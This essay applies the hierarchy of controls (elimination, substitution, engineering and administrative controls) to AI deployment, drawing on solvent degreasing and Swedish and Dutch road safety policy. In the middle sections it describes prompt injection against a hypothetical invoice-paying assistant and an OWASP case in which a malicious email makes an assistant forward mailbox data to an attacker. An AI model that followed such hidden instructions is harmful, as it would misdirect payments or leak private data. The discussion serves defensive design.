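# When to leave AI out: elimination and substitution before technical safeguards

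## The hierarchy of controls and its translation to AI

The hierarchy of controls ranks the ways to deal with a hazard at work. Its five levels are elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. An employer starts at the top and moves down when a level is not feasible or not enough. National institutes for occupational safety in Australia, Canada, Denmark and the United States recommend the ranking, and *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact* traces it to the "safety decision hierarchy" of the safety engineer Fred Manuele. Road planners have their own version, and some legislators have written the order into law.

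Much of the practical work on AI safety consists of engineering controls, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, monitors, and training that makes a model refuse certain requests. The hierarchy ranks elimination and substitution above these controls. An organisation that followed it would first ask whether to deploy the AI system at all, then whether a fixed rule or a simpler model could do the job. Only then would it ask how to guard a capable system, meaning one general or autonomous enough to do much more than its intended task. Whether this order makes sense for AI depends on the reasons for using it in factories.

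### Hazard, risk and exposure

Trichloroethylene (TCE) is a solvent that metalworking firms use to remove grease from parts before painting or welding them. It harms the nervous system, liver, kidneys, immune system and developing fetus, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's factsheet *Case Studies on Safer Alternatives for Solvent Degreasing Applications* (2017). It also causes cancer, whether people breathe it, swallow it or get it on their skin.

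TCE is a hazard, meaning something that can cause harm. *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS), distinguishes a hazard from the harm it causes. For example, the tuberculosis bacterium is a hazard, and the disease is the harm. Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. Exposure is how many people come into contact with the hazard and how often. A sealed drum of TCE in a locked store and an open tank of it beside a workbench are the same hazard, but the drum poses far less risk because nobody breathes its contents.

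A firm that moves its degreasing tank into a separate room reduces exposure but doesn't remove the hazard. The solvent is as toxic as before, and people outside the room can be exposed to it if somebody props the door open.

### One solvent, five levels

Elimination means that the shop stops needing the solvent. Lightolier, a lighting manufacturer in Massachusetts, realized that using water-soluble coolants instead of petroleum lubricants would keep parts from getting oily. Dayton Rogers, a metal stamping firm in Minneapolis, used a related solvent, 1,1,1-trichloroethane. It switched to a water-based lubricant and rebuilt its deburring line to smooth and clean parts in one step. This eliminated the separate degreasing step, and the new equipment paid for itself in about three months.

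With substitution, the shop still degreases, but with something less dangerous. The razor maker Schick replaced all the TCE at a plant in Virginia with water-based "wash boxes" on its production lines and a degreaser that uses alcohol vapour. Alcohol is flammable, so the change introduced a different hazard, though a smaller one.

Engineering controls leave the TCE in the building but keep it away from people. In its discussion of the hierarchy, CCOHS's *Hazard and Risk* suggests enclosed machines, exhaust fans that catch vapour at the source, and, for open tanks, a layer of floating balls that reduces the surface area for evaporation.

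Administrative controls change how people work around the tank. The employer rotates staff, schedules maintenance for hours when few people are in, trains everyone and puts up signs. These measures require continual labour. At Lightolier, one employee spent a tenth of the working week monitoring the TCE degreasers and doing the paperwork for used solvent. Respirators and gloves are at the bottom of the hierarchy, and they protect a worker who has the right size, wears them properly and replaces them on time.

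Employers normally combine levels, and CCOHS advises them to continue down the list until they have enough controls to protect the worker. The remaining risk is called residual risk, and somebody has to decide to accept it.

### Why the upper levels come first

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed up the main reason for putting elimination first in a motto quoted in Ellis's *Making Facilities Safer by Design*: "What you don't have, can't leak". A plant without a chemical tank doesn't need an exhaust fan for it, with a motor, filter and power supply that all have to work on every shift.

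A safeguard that is very reliable on any single occasion can still be nearly certain to fail at least once in a busy year. If each demand independently carries a one in a thousand chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure over a thousand demands is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. That chance rises with more demands.

Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, divides guards into passive ones, which work by being there, and active ones, which have to detect something and respond. The metal deck over a lawn mower's blade is passive. The switch that stops the blade when the operator lets go of the handle is active, and it can jam. Hendershot ranks protections from most to least reliable as inherent, passive, active and procedural, but says this order holds "usually (but not always)".

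*Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), places the top three levels above the other two because they work without much human action. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international standard on product safety, applies the same logic in three steps: inherently safe design, then guards, then information for use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's reasoning: measures built into the product's own characteristics tend to last, guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may ignore instructions. People also change their behaviour in response to protection. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later.

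Hansson's more interesting argument is that engineers should also protect against failures whose probability they cannot meaningfully estimate, such as a flaw in new software or a failure mechanism that nobody has thought of. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing calculation that a ship cannot sink and that lifeboats are therefore a waste of money. A good engineer fits the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. Hansson uses this argument to support safety margins and multiple barriers, but it supports removing a hazard even more strongly. Taking the solvent away prevents even the accidents with it that nobody foresaw and that no guard was designed to stop.

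Preferring the upper levels of the hierarchy is no reason to drop the lower ones while any of the hazard remains. The owners of the *Titanic* made this mistake when they treated its watertight compartments, an early barrier, as a reason to carry fewer lifeboats.

Substitution ranks below elimination because the replacement can be hazardous too. CCOHS lists 1,1,1-trichloroethane and dichloromethane as replacements to consider for carbon tetrachloride, which damages the liver and causes cancer. Both are among the solvents that factories in EPA's case studies were trying to get rid of. Hendershot recounts that in the 1930s engineers replaced toxic and flammable refrigerants with chlorofluorocarbons, which were safe for people in the kitchen, but later had to phase them out because they damaged the environment.

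### Why the design stage is the cheap moment

CDC notes that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to fit into an existing process, but the simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed. Before a plant opens, the firm can change its choice of lubricant by editing a specification. Once the plant is running, the firm has bought degreasers, trained people to run them, obtained permits for the vapour and promised customers a certain finish, and it must undo each of these to make the change. Having already bought guards also gives the firm a reason to keep the hazard.

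Late removal can still save money. Schick and the component maker Danfoss Chatleff estimate that they save $250,000 and $36,000 a year, respectively. Lockheed Martin replaced 36 of the 39 vapour degreasers at one site and cut its solvent purchases by $497,000. EPA collected these cases to encourage other firms, so they show that removal can be cheap but are little evidence of how often attempts fail.

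The same economics plausibly apply to software. A company that decides not to connect an AI system to its bank account gives up only the savings the connection would have brought. Removing the connection two years later is harder, because the clerks who knew the manual procedure have left and other systems rely on the automated one. CDC names the purchase of new equipment as another good opportunity for elimination and substitution, and for AI the equivalent would be a contract renewal or a change of model.

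### An assistant that reads email and makes payments

Suppose a company receives its suppliers' invoices by email and installs an assistant, built on a large language model, that reads the mailbox, matches invoices to orders and pays them. The hazard is a system that can make payments and acts on text that outsiders write. The assistant could pay the wrong account by mistake. It is also open to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a message. The model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's email as one stream of text, and nothing guarantees that it won't follow instructions in the email. Exposure is the number of messages and payments the assistant handles, and anybody who knows the email address can increase it.

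| Level | Solvent | Email-and-payments assistant | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Coolants that leave no grease to remove | No deployment: staff read the mail and pay the invoices | Nothing in the assistant; the manual procedure keeps its own risks |
| Substitution | Water-based cleaner | A fixed rule or form: suppliers fill in a web form, and simple software pays when the entry matches an order and a known bank account | A correct rule and accurate records |
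| Engineering controls | Enclosure, exhaust fan | Technical limits and filters: a cap on payments, a list of approved payees, a filter that looks for hidden instructions | Limits that cover the case; filters that work every time |
| Administrative controls | Job rotation, training, signs | Human approval and training: a clerk confirms each payment and learns what a suspicious one looks like | Attention, time and the authority to refuse |
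| Personal protection | Respirator, gloves | Warnings to users: a notice that the assistant makes mistakes and that users should check its work | Users who read the notice and act on it |

The bottom row matches least closely. Workplace guides usually class warning signs as administrative controls, and a respirator at least filters the air, which a notice on a screen does not. Both the respirator and the notice leave protection to the exposed person at the last moment. The row corresponds better to "information for use", the last step in Guide 51.

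The middle row combines passive and active protections, which Hendershot would separate. If the bank refuses any payment from the assistant above €500 and accepts no more than 20 a day, the company can lose at most €10,000 a day through the assistant's payments, whatever the model produces. That is close to passive protection. A filter that catches 99% of malicious emails is active protection, and it doesn't limit the loss from an email it misses. The independence assumption in the earlier arithmetic also fits the filter poorly, since an attacker who finds a wording that gets through can send it again. People in the industry call both the payment limits and the filter "guardrails", which obscures this difference.

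### What "eliminate" can mean

*Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives an example of elimination: petrol station attendants no longer risk chronic lead poisoning because refiners took the lead out of petrol. This eliminated the lead hazard but not the fire hazard, since the petrol still burns. Hendershot's general rule is that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, so designers must judge each hazard separately.

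"Eliminate" can mean at least three things for the assistant. The company can remove the whole system. It can remove one use, keeping the assistant for customer enquiries while people handle anything involving an invoice. Or it can remove one dangerous function, so that the assistant still reads invoices and prepares payments but cannot make them.

Removing a function is the mildest of these and often the most attractive. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, describes an assistant that a developer wants only for summarising mail, but whose plug-in can also send it. A malicious message tricks the assistant into searching the mailbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP's first remedy is a plug-in that can only read mail. It also recommends narrower permissions, so that the mail server would block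 sending, and human review of outgoing messages. The assistant doesn't need to send mail to summarise it, so removing that function would not make it less useful to the developer.

Eliminating a hazard from an AI system usually removes some capability too. *Agentic Email* describes a user who gives an agent read-only access to email and no internet connection, and has it write drafts to a plain text file for a person to review. This breaks up what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, contact with text from strangers, and a way to send information out. The article acknowledges that this agent is far less capable than one with full access. The missing capability may be what the company wanted to buy, which is why elimination meets more resistance in AI than in a degreasing shop, where nobody wanted TCE for its own sake.

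It can be hard to tell a removed function from a guarded one, but a workable test is whether the hazardous capability is still in place. If an assistant holds payment credentials but is instructed not to use them, the company has a safeguard, whereas it has eliminated the function if the assistant never had credentials and cannot get them.

The test is much harder to apply inside the model, because nobody can inspect a large model and confirm that it lacks certain dangerous knowledge the way an administrator can confirm that a payment tool is missing. Ziosi and colleagues compare filtering training data to inherently safe design, since a model that never learned how to make a weapon can't reveal how. They report emerging evidence that filtering can leave models robustly ignorant in complex fields such as science and engineering, but that it works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic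 language. "Machine unlearning", which tries to delete a capability after training, suppresses it in most situations, but determined users can bring it back by prompting or retraining the model. By the test above, this kind of unlearning is therefore a safeguard rather than a form of elimination.

### How the idea reached AI

The engineering literature uses one term, inherently safe design, for both elimination and substitution, the top of the ranking. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sorted 24 safety engineering principles into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. In Hansson's account, inherently safe design means excluding a hazard instead of containing it, for example by choosing fireproof materials instead of using flammable ones and keeping them cool.

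Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied the four categories to AI. Varshney illustrated inherently safe design with an airship that contains no hydrogen, as opposed to one that contains hydrogen and equipment to stop it igniting. For machine learning, the equivalent was to require models that people can interpret and to exclude input variables with no causal link to the outcome. A complex model may pick up patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere, and these are hard to detect. In an interpretable model, people can find and remove them. Varshney accepted that this approach might reduce accuracy somewhat under familiar conditions, but thought the reduction in uncertainty worth it for decisions such as medical diagnosis, loans and prison sentences. The follow-up, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), added that explaining a complex model after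 the fact does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produced the decision.

Varshney's proposal amounts to substitution, since it replaces a complicated learned model with a simpler one. Some later work did not propose even that. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adopted the four categories but judged inherently safe AI to be a long way off, and concentrated on detecting errors at run time and making models more robust.

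*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) brings back the option of not using AI. Dobbe draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Developers of a crime-prediction system can correct the bias in its outputs, but police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become the next round of training data. No change to the model removes that hazard. Dobbe hopes that analysing the whole system will help people see when using AI "is a good idea to begin with".

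The payments example is complicated by Leveson's definition of a hazard, which Dobbe adopts: a state of the system that leads to an accident when outside conditions are at their worst. In the company's case, that could be a state in which money can leave the account without a genuine order. A tired clerk or a badly written form can also cause that state. Removing the assistant eliminates the assistant as a hazard, but whether the hazard in Leveson's sense remains depends on what replaces it.

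Elimination has returned as a formal first step in the newest work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It calls hazard elimination the first line of defence, ahead of risk reduction and the acceptance of residual risk. It also objects to safety cases that begin at deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and a model that has only passed its final tests lacks that basis for safety.

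Feakins and colleagues move quickly past the top level in their own worked example, in which a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons because its training data covered those subjects. They say the scale of the data makes it impossible to design this capability out completely, and they go on to two kinds of safety training and a "risk owner" who accepts the remaining risk. The evidence on data filtering that Ziosi and colleagues cite suggests that Feakins and colleagues may have moved on too soon, at least for specialised scientific knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues treat deployment as a decision that comes before mitigation, so their list of mitigations starts with the training data of a model that somebody has already chosen to build.

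Some researchers doubt that safety engineering transfers to AI. Traditional methods assume a human operator who can take over, predictable behaviour that engineers can test, a well-defined setting and a complete specification. Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that AI systems break all of these assumptions. This is a serious problem for the lower levels of the hierarchy, because engineers cannot easily design guards against failures they cannot predict. It matters much less for elimination, which does not require predicting how the absent system would have behaved. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object instead to defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They want the field to cover every effort to prevent harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and to judge each on its merits. A company deciding whether its assistant should make payments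 could accept that view and still consider elimination first.

There is little direct evidence about AI at any level of the hierarchy. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review, sorted the dangers AI poses to workers into 14 categories and found that most of the writing on how to control them rests on opinion and experience.

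## How Safe System road policy ranks its measures

Roads offer far more evidence. In the 1990s, Sweden and the Netherlands began designing roads on the principle that people will always make mistakes, and that those mistakes should not kill anyone. This approach is called the Safe System. Sweden's version is Vision Zero and the Dutch version is Sustainable Safety. Road agencies elsewhere have since ranked safety measures, with some rankings modelled directly on the workplace hierarchy, and researchers have counted crashes before and after many of the changes to roads.

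### Energy as the hazard

*The Safe Systems Pyramid* (Ederer, Panik and colleagues, 2023) traces the physics of road safety to a study of falls. In 1942 the mechanical engineer Hugh De Haven examined eight people who had fallen from various heights and calculated the force with which each hit the ground. He concluded that a body can tolerate a great deal of force if something absorbs it or spreads it over a larger area. William Haddon, a doctor who became the first head of the US agency for vehicle safety, later argued that energy is the agent of injury, as a bacterium is the agent of a disease, and that the car only delivers it.

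A moving car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed (E = ½mv²), so halving the mass halves the energy, while halving the speed reduces it by three quarters. A car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h keeps (30/50)² = 36% of its energy. A person would reach 50 km/h after falling about ten metres, and 30 km/h after about three and a half.

How much of that energy reaches a person depends on the type of collision. In a head-on crash between two cars, the crumpling front, the seat belt and the airbag all absorb some of it. A car door offers much less protection, and a pedestrian has none. Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, therefore proposed a maximum speed for each kind of collision that a road makes possible:

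- 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians
- 50 km/h where cars can hit each other from the side
- 70 km/h where cars can meet head-on
- 100 km/h or more where a car can hit only the road's own barriers and fixtures

The figures assume well-designed cars and that everyone wears a seat belt.

People would still die at these speeds. According to *The Importance of Adopting a Safe System Approach* (2022), the risk of death reaches 20% at an impact speed of 34 km/h for a pedestrian, 50 km/h for a driver hit from the side and 74 km/h in a head-on collision. Drivers often brake before they hit something, so the risk on a road with a 50 km/h limit is lower than the risk in a 50 km/h impact. These figures are also rough. The National Academies' *Safe System Design* (2025), an American guide, puts a pedestrian's risk of death at only 10% at 37 km/h, rising to 50% at 68 km/h and 90% at 93 km/h.

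Some later recommendations are much stricter. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) recommends 20 mph (32 km/h) on British roads where cars mix with heavy goods vehicles and could collide head-on or from the side. Around schools and hospitals it recommends 10 mph. The figure of 70 km/h for head-on collisions covers only collisions between cars, which partly explains the difference. Tingvall and Haworth already doubted that a car could ever protect its occupants in a collision with a truck above a certain speed.

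### From preventing crashes to preventing deaths

Aarts (2023) recounts in *Road Safety Thematic Report* that in 1995 Sweden's director of traffic safety and its transport minister agreed that the only acceptable number of road deaths was zero. Parliament adopted the goal, which has no deadline, in October 1997. Tingvall and Haworth say planners can use zero as a picture of the finished road system when they choose strategies and set interim targets.

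Older policy tried to prevent crashes. Vision Zero assumes that crashes will happen and concentrates on deaths and on injuries from which the victim does not physically recover within a certain time. Vehicle damage and injuries that heal are largely outside its scope.

This change can reverse whether a junction is judged to have become safer. Suppose a crossroads has 20 crashes a year, two of which cause serious injuries. After the road agency rebuilds it, it has 25 crashes a year, only one of which causes serious injury. The junction is now more dangerous by the older measure but safer by the newer one. Tingvall and Haworth openly accept that a safe junction may have more crashes than a less safe one, provided that no foreseeable crash at the safe junction does lasting harm.

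Vision Zero also gave the designers of the road system ultimate responsibility for its safety. In most countries the law requires road users to avoid accidents, so after any crash at least one of them has, by definition, broken a rule. Under the Swedish principles, road users must still follow the rules, but if they break them because they don't know them, don't accept them or cannot follow them, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

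The Swedish brochure *Safe Traffic* (2021) includes road managers, the car industry, the police, politicians and legislative bodies among the designers. With so many designers, each could wait for another to act. *Sustainable Road Safety*, a factsheet from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, is clearer about who must act. It makes central government ultimately responsible and gives road authorities, planners and others specific tasks under it.

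The most contested part of Vision Zero is that it doesn't allow lives to be traded for shorter travel times or other benefits. Speed limits therefore depend on how safe the roads and cars are. On a road with no barrier between opposing lanes, the limit is the highest speed at which people can survive a head-on crash. To allow faster travel, a country has to pay for safer roads and cars.

Aarts notes that some governments announce a vision of zero deaths but then rely mainly on publicity and on teaching people to behave better.

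### Four rankings compared

For most of the twentieth century, American road safety plans listed types of measures without ranking them. The planner Julien Harvey proposed the "three Es" of engineering, education and enforcement in 1923. Ederer and colleagues object that the list implies the three are equally effective. Planners have since added equity, evaluation, economics and ergonomics, among others, but the list still doesn't show which measures a city should take first.

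Four newer schemes rank measures. *Safe System Roadway Design Hierarchy* (Hopwood, Little and Gaines, 2024) sets out the US Federal Highway Administration's version, modelled on the workplace hierarchy of controls. Ederer and colleagues combined that hierarchy with a pyramid from public health. *Safe System Assessment Framework* (Turner, Jurewicz and colleagues, 2016) contains the scheme written for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies. The Dutch scheme has three steps.

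| Ranking | Levels, most preferred first | What decides the order |
|---|---|---|
| United States: Hopwood and colleagues | Remove severe conflicts; reduce vehicle speeds; manage conflicts in time; increase attentiveness and awareness | How little the protection depends on road users' decisions |
| Safe Systems Pyramid: Ederer and colleagues | Socioeconomic factors; built environment; latent safety measures; active measures; education | How many people a measure protects and how little effort it requires of them |
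| Austroads: Turner and colleagues | Primary treatments; supporting treatments that prepare for a primary one; other supporting treatments; other considerations | How close a change comes to eliminating deaths and serious injuries in one type of crash |
| Netherlands: SWOV | Eliminate; minimise; mitigate | Whether people can get into a dangerous situation, how often they do, and how badly it ends |

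On a busy road that people need to cross, a footbridge is in the top American tier because it separates people from cars in space. Lower down, a raised crossing slows the cars, a signal gives cars and pedestrians separate turns, and better markings make drivers more likely to notice the crossing. The agency considers the top tier first and moves down if that isn't feasible, often combining several measures. It can use a lower tier as a stopgap, for instance by painting a buffer along the centre line until it has money for a barrier. The document is guidance that states do not have to follow.

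A factory safety officer might object to calling the footbridge a form of elimination. Just as many cars pass under it at the same speed, and the bridge keeps people away from them much as an enclosure keeps workers away from solvent vapour. If the hazard is a fast car, the bridge is an engineering control and lowering the car's speed resembles substitution. The American order makes more sense with Leveson's definition of a hazard as a dangerous state of the system. If that state is a fast car and a pedestrian in the same place, the bridge does eliminate it at that spot. The bridge protects the people who use it even when drivers speed, while slower traffic also protects people who cross somewhere else.

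None of the four American tiers reduces the amount of traffic. The scheme is for assessing individual sites, and an engineer who redesigns one junction has little influence over how many people drive to work. The base of the pyramid does include measures that reduce the need to travel, such as affordable housing near public transport and zoning that shortens the distances people drive. With these measures, the pyramid comes closer than the other three rankings to elimination in the factory sense, because avoiding a trip removes the energy that a crash could release.

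Ederer and colleagues concede that transport engineers have no authority over most decisions about housing and incomes. Their pyramid also doesn't account for how well a particular measure works, so a housing policy at the base won't necessarily save more lives than a roundabout. They argue for the lower levels because measures there affect more people. A speed hump affects everybody who drives over it, whereas a police patrol mostly catches the fastest drivers and an automatic braking system protects people only where somebody has bought one. Similarly, a latent measure such as an airbag works without any effort from the driver, while an active measure such as a seat belt depends on the driver putting it on.

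The Austroads method relies most on arithmetic. Assessors score seven types of crash, such as head-on, junction and pedestrian crashes, from 0 to 4 each for exposure, likelihood and severity. They multiply the three scores for each crash type and add up the products, so the maximum is 64 for a crash type and 448 for the whole road. If any of the three scores is zero, that crash type adds nothing to the total. Suppose a busy undivided highway scores 4 for exposure to head-on crashes, 3 for likelihood and 4 for severity, giving 48. If a barrier lowers the severity score to 1, the product falls to 12. If an agency closes a junction completely, exposure to junction crashes is 0 and so is the product.

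This arithmetic may help explain why Austroads lists reducing traffic volume only as a supporting treatment for pedestrians and cyclists. Cutting traffic from over 10,000 vehicles a day to just under 1,000 lowers the exposure score for most crash types from 4 to 1. This is a large improvement, but each remaining car is as dangerous as before, and the score never reaches zero while there is any traffic. Separating people from cars or slowing the cars to very low speeds can bring the score to or near zero.

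The scores are judgements, and Turner and colleagues warn that twice the score does not mean twice the risk. They also require an agency that rejects the primary treatments to write down why, which may be more useful than the scores. They favour supporting measures that allow a better one to be added later, such as a painted median wide enough for a cable barrier. The World Bank's adaptation of the ranking, which appears in iRAP's *Hierarchy of Safe System Interventions*, adds in-vehicle technology to the last column.

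In the Dutch scheme, eliminating means making a dangerous situation physically impossible. Minimising means making dangerous situations or modes of transport unattractive, so that fewer people choose them. SWOV counts two-wheeled vehicles among the inherently less safe modes. Read literally, this step could justify discouraging cycling, even though SWOV also treats protecting cyclists as a starting point. Under the pyramid, by contrast, replacing a car trip with a bicycle trip counts as progress because it puts less energy on the road. The two rankings differ over whether to put first the traveller's own risk or the risk the traveller creates for others.

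### Roundabouts

At a conventional crossroads with traffic signals, safety depends on every driver obeying them. Over the decades, engineers have added turn arrows and flashing warnings and retimed the signals, but a driver who runs a red light can still hit the side of another car at full speed. Even at a legal speed, the car door may not protect the person behind it.

Drivers have to slow down to get around a roundabout's central island, and they join traffic moving in roughly the same direction, so a car that fails to give way usually strikes another at a shallow angle. Hopwood and colleagues place roundabouts in both of their top two tiers because they remove the crossing conflict and reduce speed. Austroads classes them as a primary treatment.

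The evidence for roundabouts is strong. *Road safety effects of roundabouts* (2017) pooled 154 estimates from 44 studies of junctions converted to roundabouts. Fatal crashes fell by about 65% and injury crashes by about 40%. The effect on crashes that damaged only property was ambiguous and varied with the statistical model. The analysis found a weak sign that journals had favoured positive results, but correcting for it made little difference. An earlier review of studies from outside the United States, *Effects on road safety of converting intersections to roundabouts*, found that damage-only crashes often increase after three-way junctions are converted.

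Before-and-after studies can overstate the benefit of rebuilding a junction, because agencies tend to rebuild after a bad run of crashes, and such a run often ends by itself (regression to the mean). Trafitec's *Sikkerhedseffekter af rundkørsler* (2023), a study of 332 Danish roundabouts, corrects for this and for the general trend in crashes. Deaths fell by 87%, injuries by 60% and damage-only crashes by 16%. The reduction was larger for more severe harm, as expected from the energy argument.

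A roundabout's effect on crashes also depends on its design. Streetsblog California's *Study* (2022) is a news report on research in Carmel, Indiana, a city with an unusually large number of roundabouts. It says single-lane roundabouts there cut both injury and damage-only crashes roughly in half. At multi-lane roundabouts, total crashes rose but injury crashes fell by 15%, a trade that Vision Zero accepts.

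Converting junctions to roundabouts can make them more dangerous for cyclists, however. In Flanders, injury crashes involving cyclists rose by about a quarter after such conversions. A cyclist has no crumple zone, so an impact angle and speed that are safe for car occupants may still be dangerous for a rider. In the Danish study, roundabouts with coloured cycle lanes had worse results than those with similar uncoloured lanes.

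### 2+1 roads

Sweden's best-known structural measure, the 2+1 road, is meant to prevent head-on crashes on rural roads. It has three lanes, two in one direction and one in the other, with a steel cable barrier separating opposing traffic. The extra lane changes sides every few kilometres, so drivers in both directions get regular chances to overtake. A driver who falls asleep and drifts across the road hits the barrier instead of an oncoming car, and the cable absorbs energy as it gives way.

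The barrier is a passive protection, like Hendershot's metal deck over the mower blade, because it doesn't have to detect anything. Both rankings place it at the top but describe its effect differently. Hopwood and colleagues treat a median barrier as removing a severe conflict, while Austroads marks flexible barriers as reducing only severity, because the sleeping driver still crashes.

The barrier also affects the permitted speed. Under Tingvall and Haworth's figures, a road where cars can meet head-on should have a limit of 70 km/h, and a road where neither head-on nor side impacts can happen can have a limit above 100 km/h. According to the National Academies, traffic on the Swedish roads moves at about 80 km/h.

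Aarts reports an estimate that 4,000 km of these roads save 100 lives a year, or one life for every 40 km. This is a single figure with no margin of error, so it deserves less confidence than the pooled roundabout studies. Evidence on barriers in general is consistent with it. *The Importance of Adopting a Safe System Approach* compares continuous flexible barriers, in the middle and along the sides of high-speed roads, with milder treatments such as reflective signs, rumble lines and sealed shoulders. The milder treatments reduce injury crashes by 10–30%, leaving a residual risk of 70–90%, compared with about 10–15% for continuous barriers. The figures for milder treatments cover all injury crashes, while those for barriers cover only severe outcomes, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain all of it.

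The same paper acknowledges that governments will not be able to afford barriers on vast lengths of high-speed road in the foreseeable future. It argues that lowering the speed is the only workable way to eliminate severe injuries on most of those roads.

### National results

The Netherlands has the most detailed national evaluation. Between 1998 and 2007, the government and local authorities sorted nearly all roads by function, greatly expanded the areas with limits of 30 and 60 km/h, and increased enforcement against speeding and drink-driving. SWOV estimates that deaths in 2007 were 30% lower than they would have been without these measures, and that the measures saved 1,600 to 1,700 lives over the period. The benefits were two to four times the costs.

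Sweden built 2+1 roads and roundabouts, cut many urban limits from 50 to 30 km/h and rural ones from 90 to 80, and installed speed cameras. Deaths fell by more than half compared with the period before Vision Zero, according to Aarts. Norway took similar measures after adopting the policy in 2000. Its road deaths had been falling by 2.1% a year since 1970, and between 2001 and 2017 they fell by 6.1% a year. At the old rate, deaths would have fallen to about 70% of their original level over those 17 years. They fell to about 34%, roughly half of what the old trend implied.

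These comparisons all depend on a guess about what would otherwise have happened. The guess for Norway is that the trend of the previous thirty years would have continued. But cars became safer over the same period, and better emergency care or changes in how much people drove could also have altered the trend. *Evidence-based and data-driven road safety management* (2015) acknowledges that researchers have a fair understanding of why road safety improved in highly motorised countries, but no conclusive evidence.

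The policies also combined several measures. The Dutch one included both slower roads and more policing, which the rankings place at very different levels. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a fall in national deaths how much of it came from the preferred measures, or whether the country would have done worse by spending the same money in another order. They can evaluate individual measures such as roundabouts by comparing hundreds of sites and correcting for trends. But a country adopts a national policy only once, and researchers cannot observe what would have happened there without the policy.

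In *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, Elvik and Nævestad (2023) defined key elements of Norway's Safe System policy in measurable terms and tested whether changes in them matched changes in the number of deaths and serious injuries. The patterns were broadly what the theory predicted, but they could not establish from their models that the policy caused the decline in deaths and serious injuries. They still consider it highly likely that the policy contributed. That seems reasonable given how well some of its components perform by themselves, but the size of the contribution remains uncertain.

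In Intertraffic's *Speeding up the mobility transition*, SWOV director Peter van der Knaap says that Dutch road safety deteriorated over the following decade and that the country, once firmly among the world's top three, ranked eleventh in Europe in 2018. Deaths among cyclists had not really fallen. The measures of 1998–2007 had concentrated on crashes involving motor vehicles, and most of the lives they saved were in those crashes.

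## What road policy chose between technology and structural change

Countries that adopted the Safe System mostly pursued safer vehicles and safer roads together. Critics say they neglected another option, reducing the amount of driving. Rebuilding a junction, slowing traffic and cutting car trips are structural changes because they alter the road or the traffic itself. A device in a car is usually a safeguard, meant to prevent traffic from doing harm without changing the traffic.

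### Devices in cars

Supporters of Vision Zero assume that technology can solve most road safety problems, and they count roundabouts and median barriers as technology, along with devices in cars. Traditionally, investigators blamed road users' behaviour for about 95% of crashes, and many officials concluded that the remedy was to teach people to behave better. But a crash usually has several causes. When a drunk driver hits a tree, the causes include the drinking, the tree's position next to the road and a car that lets a drunk person start it. Supporters of Vision Zero ask which cause is easiest to change, and engineers can change cars and roadsides more reliably than anyone can change the habits of millions of drivers.

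In a 2006 study of 3,000 Swedish drivers, Krafft and colleagues found that 82.3% wore a seat belt in cars without a reminder, 93.0% in cars with a mild reminder and 98.9% in cars with a full one. The share of drivers without a belt was therefore 17.7% with no reminder and 1.1% with a full one. People who bought cars with reminders may have been more careful to begin with, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Reminders also make structural measures work better. Tingvall and Haworth assumed that everybody wears a belt when they proposed maximum speeds, so a 70 km/h limit on an undivided road protects a driver without a belt much less.

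An alcohol interlock tests the driver's breath and prevents the vehicle from starting if it detects too much alcohol. By 2017, 97% of the buses in Swedish public transport had one. The World Health Organization estimates that 5% to 35% of road deaths are related to alcohol, depending on the country, so interlocks could prevent many deaths if they spread to private cars.

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid, and prevents 30–50% of fatal single-vehicle crashes in ordinary cars and 50–70% in sport utility vehicles. Automatic emergency braking stops the car when its sensors detect an obstacle and the driver doesn't react. Both are active protections in Hendershot's sense because they have to detect something and respond, but the evidence for stability control is about as good as that for roundabouts. Kahane estimated in 2015 that technologies associated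 with American vehicle safety standards had prevented more than 600,000 deaths between 1960 and 2012.

Vehicle safety devices can also be cheap. In 2019, Wallbank and colleagues forecast that requiring stability control, better protection for pedestrians in a collision, and automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico would save about 14,000 lives between 2020 and 2030. The equipment would cost about $50, $258 and $261 per car, respectively. A country that needs decades to rebuild its roads can also change its rules for new cars much sooner.

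### How many people a measure reaches

Ederer and colleagues accept that these devices work but rank them below street design because they protect people only where somebody has fitted them. Manufacturers tend to put the newest devices in their more expensive models, so wealthier buyers benefit first.

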